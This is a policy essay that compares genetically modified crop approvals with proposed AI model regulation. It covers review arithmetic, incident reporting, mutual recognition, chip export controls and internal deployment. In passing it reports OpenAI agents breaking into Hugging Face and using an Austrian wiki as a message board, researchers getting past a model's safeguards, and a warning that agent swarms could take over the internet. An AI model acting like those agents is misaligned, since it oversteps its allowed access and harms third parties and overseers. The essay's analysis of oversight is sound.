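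Open-weight models are closer to Brazil's smuggled soybeans. Once the product has spread, a government has to look for businesses that users still depend on. In Brazil these were the grain buyers, who collected Monsanto's royalties. For AI they are the companies that host large models, though someone who runs a small model at home doesn't need a host.

The comparison is weakest for harm that crosses borders. Japan could protect its people from StarLink maize by keeping it out, because the maize could hurt only those who ate it. A country that refuses an AI model protects its own users from the model's mistakes, but a hacker abroad can still use the model against that country's hospitals. When OpenAI's agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, they were running on OpenAI's systems, so an Austrian ban on the model would not have stopped them.

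### Whether several reviews are safer than one

Suppose that n regulators review the same model, that each catches a particular flaw with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. All of them miss the flaw with probability (1 − p)^n. If the developer has to wait until every regulator has approved, then

chance of catching the flaw = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p = 0.6, for example, one regulator catches the flaw 60% of the time, two catch it 84%, and three catch it 93.6%, so each extra review helps less than the one before.

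The result changes if the developer can release the model after a single approval. If the fastest regulator's decision is final, the chance that the flaw stops the release is back to 60%. If a developer that fails in one country can try the next, all three regulators must catch the flaw to stop the release, and the chance falls to 0.6³, or 21.6%, which is worse than with one regulator. One approval is enough in practice for open weights, because people everywhere can download them once they are published in one country. The same is true of hosted models when the danger is an attack on people in other countries.

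Even if the developer waits for everyone, the regulators' mistakes may not be independent. Let c be the share of flaws for which they all rely on the same evidence, so that they all succeed or all fail. Then

chance of catching the flaw = c × p + (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

When c is one half, three regulators catch 76.8% of flaws instead of 93.6%. Copying has a similar effect. If two of the three regulators each adopt the first one's decision half the time instead of doing their own review, the three catch 80.4% of flaws.

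| Arrangement (illustrative figures) | Chance of catching the flaw |
|---|---|
| Release waits for three independent reviews | 93.6% |
| Release waits for three reviews, two of which are copies half the time | 80.4% |
| Release waits for three reviews that share evidence on half of all flaws | 76.8% |
| Release follows the first decision | 60% |
| Developer tries three regulators until one approves | 21.6% |
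| Release follows the decision of a lenient regulator who catches 20% of flaws | 20% |

Crop regulators rely on a lot of the same evidence, since they all read test results that the developer supplied. China is a partial exception. ITIF's *The Price of Folly*, a 2016 commentary from an American technology think tank, criticizes China for demanding its own field trials and animal feeding studies even for crops it would only import. It notes that an animal's digestion does not depend on where it lives. Repeating a study in China can still expose a fluke or a badly run experiment, but not a danger the study was not designed to find.

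AI regulators could end up sharing evidence in the same way. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law under which the American testing centre would develop its methods with the companies it tests. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that there is still no agreed way to measure some of the central risks, such as a developer losing control of a model. If other countries adopted the centre's methods, their tests would also miss any risks those methods fail to detect.

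The number of regulators can also be a misleading measure of how thoroughly a model has been checked, because a second review doesn't help catch a flaw that only the first one tests for. The White House framework tests hacking ability, while China's tests partly concern political answers.

There is also little reason to think that p is as high as 60% for the most serious flaws. At the end of November, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described current safety methods as having "significant limitations" and found no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If each regulator caught only 10% of such flaws, three independent reviews would still miss 73% of them. Better tests would then improve safety more than additional regulators would, since raising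 p from 10% to 40% at a single regulator would catch more of these flaws than adding two more regulators at 10%.

### What the crop record can and cannot measure

The crop cases are good evidence about what delay costs, because there are figures for refused cargoes, lost sales and court settlements, even if economists disagree about them. But there are no such figures for any harm that a review prevented.

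Confirmed harms to health are scarce. ITIF's commentary, whose author also worked on the study by Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, asserts that there is no verified case of a GM crop harming people, animals or the environment. The StarLink investigation found no antibodies in anyone's blood, which is consistent with the claim about people. The commentary is less reliable on costs. It says a European soybean shortage raised prices by between 23% and more than 600%, but those figures match the European Commission's simulation of a stoppage that never took place.

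A clean safety record has several possible explanations, which are hard to tell apart from the record alone. The crops may have been harmless from the start, regulators may have kept the dangerous ones out, or companies may have dropped risky projects because they expected to fail the review.

The record supports only a limited conclusion about safety. If none of about 200 approved events has caused a detectable harm, the statistical rule of three (three divided by the number of cases) puts the share of harmful events among them below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. That is reassuring about crops that passed at least one review, provided that someone would have noticed the harm, but the estimate doesn't cover crops that were never approved.

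The people who ate or planted unapproved crops are the nearest thing to a control group. Brazilian farmers grew illegal soybeans for years, and LL601 rice and Triffid flax reached supermarkets. But regulators had already assessed the soybeans, Triffid and the protein in LL601. Only StarLink corn reached consumers with an open question about its safety. We are therefore mostly comparing crops that had passed several reviews with crops that had passed fewer.

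The cases suggest that another full review of a crop already approved elsewhere adds little. China eventually approved MIR162 and event 5307, and the EU approved MON88017 and MIR604, so the later regulators apparently found no reason to keep out events that the United States had cleared earlier. These four events are not a fair sample, because they became known by disrupting trade. Meanwhile, the European Food Safety Authority's average review time rose from 29 months in 2011 to 60 months in 2015, according to industry figures cited by ITIF.

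### AI incidents as evidence

The AI incidents of 2026 provide much more direct evidence of hazard. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office and the public, and that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

In November someone attacked the computer systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had made it possible (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Investigators were still investigating the attack, and the statement did not name a model.

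Both incidents are weak evidence for requiring approval before release, and better arguments for securing tests, reporting accidents and strengthening defences. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they reached Hugging Face, so a rule that applies only at release would not have covered them. The attackers in Britain may have used a model that had been on sale for a year, or an open one.

The Fable 5 case is stronger evidence that an extra reviewer can help. Amazon researchers got around some of the model's safeguards even though AISI had helped test them. No later reviewer made a comparable discovery in the crop cases. This difference makes sense because a user can try thousands of new ways to defeat a model's safeguards, while the DNA inserted into a maize plant stays the same however it is tested.

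Incident counts depend on testing and disclosure as well as on how often incidents happen. Germany reported most of the linseed contamination partly because it tested so much, and a company that discloses its accidents will likewise look worse than one that hides them. Reporting rules also differ. CSIS found that New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline, while deadlines in California's law and the EU's code of practice depend on severity. Until more developers report on the same terms, a rise in the count could reflect more accidents or just more disclosure.

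The incidents are also a poor guide to catastrophes. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from July, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Nothing published about the Hugging Face break-in suggests damage on that scale. Constantin reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It will be clear by September 2027 whether this forecast was right.

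### Weighing the delay against the hazard

A delay costs whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. An extra review is worth that cost if

f × g × H > D × B

where f is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, g is the extra chance that the review catches it, H is the harm it would cause, D is the number of days that the review adds, and B is the model's daily benefit.

Suppose, for illustration, that f is 5%, the model is worth $10 million a day and each review takes 30 days. The delay from one review costs $300 million. With the earlier figure of p = 0.6, the first review is worthwhile if the flaw would cause more than $10 billion of harm. A third review adds 9.6 percentage points to the chance of catching the flaw, so it is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed $62.5 billion.

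That calculation assumes that the reviews run one after another. If all three regulators start on the same day and each take 30 days, the second and third reviews add no delay. Whether the reviews overlap can therefore matter more than how many there are. China required another country to approve a GM crop first, so its own review had to wait for that country's to finish, which is the slowest arrangement.

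A delay can also improve an AI model in ways it cannot improve a crop. The DNA insertion in MIR162 did not change during four years of Chinese review. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on its safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The count is Anthropic's own and does not show how serious the problems were, but it suggests that a delay is more useful when people have useful work to do during it.

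Security tools are the hardest case because the same model can find vulnerabilities for both defenders and attackers. A delay helps only if defenders get early access and attackers cannot already download an equally capable open model.

On this evidence, a short review of a model that clearly exceeds everything available is probably worthwhile, especially if several governments carry it out at the same time, but a series of national reviews done one after another probably isn't. Reviewers would have little to catch in a model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which performed about as well as one already on sale.

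### Shared assessment and recognition of foreign approvals

Crop regulators have tried several ways to avoid repeating one another's work. The best documented is a joint process between Health Canada and Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ). The two agencies began studying the idea in 2013 but did not test it until 2020.

Health Canada and FSANZ share safety assessments of genetically modified foods, with one agency assessing the food and the other reviewing that assessment. Health Canada led on a herbicide-tolerant canola, and both agencies finished in April 2021. FSANZ led on an insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant maize and finished in February 2024, while Health Canada finished that July. Sharing the scientific work therefore closed the gap for the canola but left a five-month gap for the maize.

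FSANZ's guidance requires the developer to give both agencies identical information and let them exchange confidential material. Each agency still makes its own decision, so either country can still refuse. FSANZ has since opened the process to other applicants. It reports savings of time and money but gives no figures, and two products are too few to establish how much faster the process is.

The main practical obstacle in the first trial was report format. Health Canada had to write its assessment in FSANZ's style, and the agencies expected trouble if the format changed with every partner, so they wrote a common template for the second trial. AI regulators would face the same problem on a larger scale. Khan points out that the American voluntary commitments, the EU's code of practice and the state laws do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats.

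A shared assessment makes the two agencies more likely to make the same mistakes, because the second agency starts from the first one's work. For crops this is a small drawback, since the later reviews seem to have found little. For an AI model, it would be safer for governments to share test results but for each to attack the safeguards in its own way.

Vietnam relies more on foreign decisions. Under rules that took effect in early 2026, it reviews a GM product for food or feed in 45 working days instead of 90 if at least five OECD or G20 countries have already cleared it, according to ISAAA's *Vietnam Updates Regulatory Framework for Agricultural Biotechnology*. Fructidor's *Vietnam simplifies approval procedures for biotechnology food products* reports that Vietnam also merged separate approval procedures into one.

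This saves about nine weeks once the fifth approval has arrived, but that approval may come years after the first. The rule works for a small importer that is willing to follow others. If every country waited for five others, none would approve anything. Five approvals may also amount to much less than five independent checks, since the regulators probably read similar dossiers.

The same approach would be slow for AI. If a frontier model stayed at the frontier for six months, Vietnam's 45 working days would take up about a third of that time, and they would start only after five other countries had finished their reviews. Countries would have to begin recognition with the first trustworthy review, which makes the choice of that reviewer critical.

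Diplomatic pressure has achieved less than either method. The US Department of Agriculture paid for the study by Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues partly to persuade China to shorten its delays. ITIF wrote in 2016 that recent talks with China on the subject "went nowhere".

### What joint testing by AI institutes has achieved

Testing by government institutes is the closest thing AI has to shared assessment. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 together in July. They also separately estimated how far GLM-5.2 trailed in hacking ability and got about the same result, which makes the estimate more credible than one from a single team.

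Joint testing has not led to joint decisions. AISI had worked on Fable 5, but the US government did not exempt Britain when it barred foreign users, and the developers of the Chinese models did not need either institute's approval. The common Codex guideline for GM food likewise did not lead to joint decisions.

Britain now wants to extend the testing. The Prime Minister's Office has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and the latest budget put another £500 million towards testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services. A country without its own laboratory could gain a great deal from AISI's expertise. But if many countries came to depend on AISI, a flaw it missed would get past all of them.

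### The proposals of 2026

The laws and agreements now under discussion would change both how well reviewers detect flaws and what they can do about them.

The most far-reaching proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), names five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most capable models. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, and a government could block a model's training as well as its release. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) calls this combination "something close to a license to train".

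Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that American states could exceed, and he intends the principles for other countries too. A common minimum would be most useful against harm that crosses borders, because it would raise the standard of the most lenient regulator. Regulators could still decide at different times, and every state or country that went further would add another timetable.

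The proposal has so far led only to voluntary steps by one company, Anthropic, which has begun working with outside evaluators and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Terry (2026) describes a poor reception outside Anthropic. Anthropic would also benefit from rules that bind its competitors, which is a reason to examine the details but does not make the idea wrong.

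OpenAI's June blueprint would require a government agency to evaluate each model before release, but the agency could not block the model. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could launch anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up. A deadline prevents waits like MIR162's in China, but an understaffed agency would let models through unreviewed. Letting the agency extend the deadline once, with published reasons, would reduce both risks.

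The blueprint would replace state laws with a federal system whose tests do not yet exist. Khan also warns that if Congress cancelled the state laws first, there could be years with neither. Unlike the blueprint, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, would let the government stop a launch that could well lead to catastrophe.

Under the FRONTIER Act, private reviewers licensed by the Commerce Department would assess developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if the expected benefits of its model outweighed the catastrophic risk. This test at least makes the reviewer consider the benefits that a delay would forgo, but it relies heavily on judgement, since nobody can measure the benefits or the risk precisely.

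The bill tries to discourage lenient reviewers. To get a licence, a reviewer must prove it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose the licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected. The smaller of the large developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending, would hire their own auditor each year. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, but the developer could still pay the auditor's fee and prefer auditors known to be lenient.

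Any American licensing system would need a new law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined the likely court challenges and concluded that an approval requirement could probably survive them, even if courts treated AI development as protected speech. Their main worry is that AI may change faster than an agency can make rules, since it normally has to consult the public and justify each new one.

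Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is seeking an international agreement before a dedicated British law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" with four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI serves the public and stays out of criminals' hands.

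The G20 includes both the United States and China, while domestic commitments cannot cover both. The September White House accord covers only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, all of them American (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). An agreement to report incidents could also help without a common approval date, because a warning from one country can reach the others before they finish their own reviews. Amodei mentions one small start, an incident hotline that the White House has taken steps to set up with China.

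### Predictions for safety

The forecasts below run to the end of 2027. The percentages are judgements based on the crop and AI cases, not the results of a calculation.

| Forecast | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A developer discloses a serious incident involving a frontier model that it had not yet released | 90% |
| A government tester publicly reports a serious weakness in a frontier model that another government had already tested | 70% |
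| No two governments agree to be bound by each other's reviews of frontier models | 90% |
| G20 members agree on a text that covers most of the Manchester Compact's four aims | 55% |
| If they do, the text gives no international body the power to delay or withdraw a model | 95% |
| The United States enacts a law that lets a federal agency block the release of a frontier model | 20% |
| If a national review keeps a leading hosted model from users for more than six months, an open-weight model matches it on independent tests before the review ends | 75% |
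| No health authority confirms an illness caused by traces of a GM crop that another country had approved as food | 97% |

The figure for an American law is low because one would be hard to get through Congress and past the president. According to Parekh, Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, but the president still has to sign it. The prediction about binding reviews relies more on the record of crop approvals, where even Canada, Australia and New Zealand kept making separate decisions after agreeing to share the scientific work.

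The forecast that a second government will find a new weakness is the best test of whether crops are a misleading guide to AI safety. The crop evidence alone would justify a probability well below 70%. The forecast is set at 70% because Fable 5's safeguards failed against a new technique after expert testers had examined them. If governments keep retesting one another's models but publish no new weaknesses by the end of 2027, the case for separate national reviews will be much weaker.

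## Where AI development would move

Strict or slow approval can also affect where companies build AI models, and so which government can inspect the work. A developer that wants to avoid a regulator has five main options, some of which don't require relocating.

| Response | What crop developers did | AI evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Move research | Field trials left Europe, many laboratories stayed | No known case of a leading developer moving to avoid approval |
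| Train models in another country | Ran some field trials in Argentina and the UK | Chinese companies rented data centres in Southeast Asia because of US chip controls |
| Launch elsewhere first | Sold new traits in the Americas | Dozens of late releases in the EU and the UK |
| Leave the market | BASF gave up on EU approval for its potatoes | Meta left the EU out of Llama 4's initial release |
| Keep the model for internal deployment | No close equivalent | Developers use new models themselves before releasing them |

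Launching elsewhere first is the response with the most evidence, which comes from GovAI's count of late releases. It is also the easiest, because the company only has to change the launch date.

### Rules on sale, development and export

Moving helps a developer only if the rules depend on where it works, and the EU's AI Act depends on where the model is sold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act covers companies outside the EU that make a model available there, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. If OpenAI moved from San Francisco to Singapore, its European duties would stay the same unless it gave up its European customers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways to avoid the Act, notes that some commentators see this scope as an attempt "to eliminate opportunities for regulatory arbitrage". China's import rules likewise required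 seed companies to get Chinese approval wherever they had bred the maize.

A development-based rule applies where the work takes place, as permits for crop field trials do. Requiring a permit to train a model would be one example, and Amodei's proposal to let governments block training comes close. A developer could train the model abroad and still sell it in the country it had left, unless that country also regulated sales.

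Export rules apply to whatever leaves the country or reaches foreigners. A developer moving abroad to escape them would have to take its chips, model weights and staff along, and if those also need export licences, it would need the government's permission to leave. The reach of American export law is unclear. Rasser points out that when a foreigner uses a hosted model, the software never leaves the American server, so export law may not apply.

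The difference can be put as a simple calculation:

gain from moving = (days of delay avoided × value of each day) − cost of moving

Under a sale-based rule, moving abroad doesn't avoid the delay, so it only adds to the developer's costs. Suppose a development-based rule delays two models a year by 30 days each, and each day of delay costs the developer $10 million. The delays then cost $600 million a year. If training abroad would add $1 billion a year to the developer's costs, it stays. If reviews take 90 days, the delays cost $1.8 billion a year, and it leaves. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why developers might accept a short review but move abroad to avoid a long one.

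### Chinese training in Southeast Asia

The clearest case of regulation moving AI work involves export controls on chips rather than approval of models. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but for years the rules generally allowed a Chinese company to rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. In August 2026 the Chinese business magazine Caijing reported that many companies had settled on training models abroad and answering users' requests at home, because answering requests takes less computing power. Contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around the controls.

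Washington then extended the controls to rented computing. In January the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 to treat remote access to chips as an export, but the administration acted while the bill was still with the Senate. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, describes a new rule that requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Data centres anywhere in the world also need a licence to serve companies headquartered in China. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) calls this closing a loophole.

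Companies reacted within weeks, some before the rule arrived. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that by 12 November Chinese developers were hurrying to reserve capacity while they still could. By 1 December Nvidia had told its partners in the region it was temporarily suspending shipments (Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*). A day later, AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 spending to Chinese suppliers.

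Changing a budget is much quicker than replacing the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling has filled part of the gap. The median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Brazilian farmers could grow more soybeans from smuggled seed, but each additional smuggled chip has to cross the border, so export controls can still limit how much a developer trains even when some chips get through.

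Only the computing moved to Southeast Asia. Engineers in China could submit computing jobs over the internet, so the companies did not have to move their staff or headquarters.

### Computing power, electricity, capital and staff

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI used customs records and Chinese production data to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022, and in October 2026 put the American share at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%. The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is in Tennessee. A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI examined has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

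It is harder to say where developers trained particular models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, credits the United States with 59 notable models in 2025 and China with 35. In a chart based on Epoch AI's data, Dror Poleg attributes nearly all the computing used to train frontier models to the two countries. But Poleg assigns each model to the country associated with it, so a Moonshot model trained in Thailand would count as Chinese. These figures would not change if a company moved its training abroad but kept its headquarters at home.

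Ownership of AI computing power is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, including what they had abroad. A developer that left the United States would probably rent from one of these companies, which the American government can still regulate.

Capital also keeps developers in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. In October 2025, the European Commission announced €1 billion for AI research and adoption, less than 0.2% of that sum. The two budgets pay for different things, but the gap suggests that Europe would train few frontier models even if it repealed the AI Act.

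California attracted $218 billion of private AI investment in 2025, more than three-quarters of the American total, according to The Next Web (2026). Its legislature had spent two years debating rules for frontier models, and the governor signed S.B. 53 that September. The prospect of a disclosure law evidently didn't deter investors, but they might react differently to a law that could block a model's release.

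Some training may move to where electricity is available, whatever regulators do. Carnegie reports that American projects face tightening limits on grid capacity, permits and political support, while Gulf states are offering energy and capital. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, expects companies to favour places with cheap power, few obstacles to construction and financial incentives. If a developer opens a data centre in Abu Dhabi after Congress passes a licensing law, the law may have played no part in the decision.

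Changes in where AI researchers work can also have causes other than model regulation. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. No American law required approval of AI models in those years, so model regulation cannot explain the fall. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country.

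### Warnings, surveys and actual moves

Research on regulatory arbitrage in AI contains many more warnings about relocation than recorded cases of it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that developers and data-centre companies could move their businesses, or just their computing jobs, to countries with weaker rules. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) lists "regulatory flight" among the reasons organizations decide not to develop a system in a particular region. Both describe a plausible risk without estimating how often it happens.

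Companies that want lighter rules make the same prediction. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage will push development towards countries with minimal oversight. The paper disputes the assumption that safety rules slow developers that much, and calls the idea of a Chinese "wild west" largely a myth. China's filing system supports that objection, since a company that moved there to avoid regulators would still need permission to launch a public chatbot.

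Surveys show that regulation affects products, but not that it drives companies away. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead* (Jones, 2025) reports that nearly 60% of small European technology companies told a trade group that regulation had delayed their product development. So did 44% of small American companies. The United States had no federal law like the AI Act, so the European rules can explain at most part of the 60%. A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features. The article gives no figure for companies that moved. The trade group wants lighter regulation.

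Developers could also look for a lenient regulator without leaving the EU. Under the AI Act, national authorities run "sandboxes", in which companies test new systems under supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that companies will choose the sandbox that seems least strict if the authorities apply the law differently. Choosing a sandbox this way would cost much less than leaving the EU, so developers will probably do it sooner.

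*Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency, offers a better way to measure such moves. It looks at sales of new digital tokens around July 2017, when American securities enforcement became stricter but no Europe-wide rules changed. A jump in European sales at that point would suggest that issuers had moved. Researchers could run the same test on AI training after one country introduces a permit, but they should expect a smaller effect because token sales were easier to relocate than the very large data centre a frontier developer needs.

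### Models that stay inside the company

A seed company earns nothing from a genetically modified crop that farmers aren't allowed to plant. It can breed new varieties from the crop, but any that inherit the inserted DNA will still need approval. An AI developer, by contrast, can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Because the next model is a separate product, a regulator that acts only at release may never examine the earlier model that helped build it. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use therefore determines which models the public gets later, and how soon.

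Developers already use models internally before releasing them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. For its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the research organization METR got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Pistillo cites METR's finding that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

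A review before release could widen that gap. If the developer's staff keep using the model during the review, a 30-day review would lengthen the gap from two months to three, and a six-month review would lengthen it to eight. In the six-month case, the developer would lose six months of sales but could still use the model in its research, while outside researchers and network defenders would go without it. However, few developers could hold a model back for long, because they need customers to pay for the next round of computing.

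Internal models may also be riskier than released ones. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often give their own researchers versions trained to comply with any request, and may let an internal system change code or start training runs. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) writes that OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

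### How far the AI Act reaches internal models

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other software such as an interface and tools. The Act applies to a system once a company puts it into service, even for the company's own use, but to a general-purpose model only once the company places it on the market. On a quick reading, a model that never goes on sale is exempt.

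Pistillo argues that the Act still covers most internal models. Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory passages, treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Developers normally have to do this, because a model cannot run experiments without tools.

The same recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission's FAQ counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects rights in the EU. A model that designs its commercial successor might well qualify, but the FAQ does not mention that case.

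Two research exemptions complicate matters. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service only for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because the Act treats research aimed at a product separately. A small model built to study deception would probably be exempt, while one that speeds up training of the next chatbot would not. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service, which covers much of the development work.

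Location matters too, although the Act is otherwise based on sale. The Act may apply if an American company's staff in Paris use an internal system or its output. The case for applying it is much weaker if the company restricts both to California. Keeping an internal model away from European employees could therefore be an effective form of regulatory arbitrage. Pistillo calls the whole question open, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it.

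The Commission may still hear about a large model early, because a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once the model's training passes 10^25 calculations, or once the provider knows that training will pass that threshold. But a developer does not need permission to use the model internally.

American state laws are clearer on this point but also weak. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) confirms that California and New York require large developers to cover internal use in their safety frameworks. Kwon and Casper add that developers must send regulators quarterly risk summaries, which nobody independently checks.

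*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating each model. Such a law might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year, so a developer could not avoid it by keeping its best model unreleased. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds partly follow this approach.

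### Predictions for each kind of rule

Each forecast below applies only if the condition in the first column is met. The percentages are again judgements.

| Condition | What would happen, and how soon | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU requires approval before a frontier model goes on sale | Some launches slip from the next major release onwards; no leading developer moves its main research or training because of the rule within two years | 85% | A leading developer moves either one, cites the rule and keeps selling in the EU |
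| The United States requires a permit for each frontier training run, with reviews of 90 days or more | At least one leading developer moves a major training run abroad within a year; most researchers stay | 60% | A year later, every leading American developer still does its largest runs at home |
| The United States bars foreigners from a leading model for more than three months | Customers start leaving within weeks and some foreign researchers within a year; the developer itself stays | 75% | The developer moves abroad and serves foreign customers without a licence |
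| The chip rule of November 2026 stays in force through 2027 | Chinese developers do less of their training in Southeast Asia by the end of 2027 | 70% | Their computing use there is as high as before the rule |
| A review delays a frontier model's release by more than three months | The gap between internal and public models grows beyond two months during the delay | 80% | METR or a similar tester finds a gap of two months or less |

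The forecast for a training permit is the least certain because it depends on how the law is written. Under the November chip rule, companies with American headquarters can still ship advanced chips to Malaysia without a licence. If Congress required a permit only for training on American soil, these companies could use that exemption to train in Johor. Congress could prevent this by applying the permit to American companies wherever they train. To avoid the permit, they would then have to move their headquarters, which is much harder.

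An order barring foreigners is the most likely of these rules to move research to other countries. A foreign researcher who cannot use their company's best model for months has a good reason to look for a job abroad. Anthropic's foreign staff had little time to leave in June, because the order ended within three weeks.
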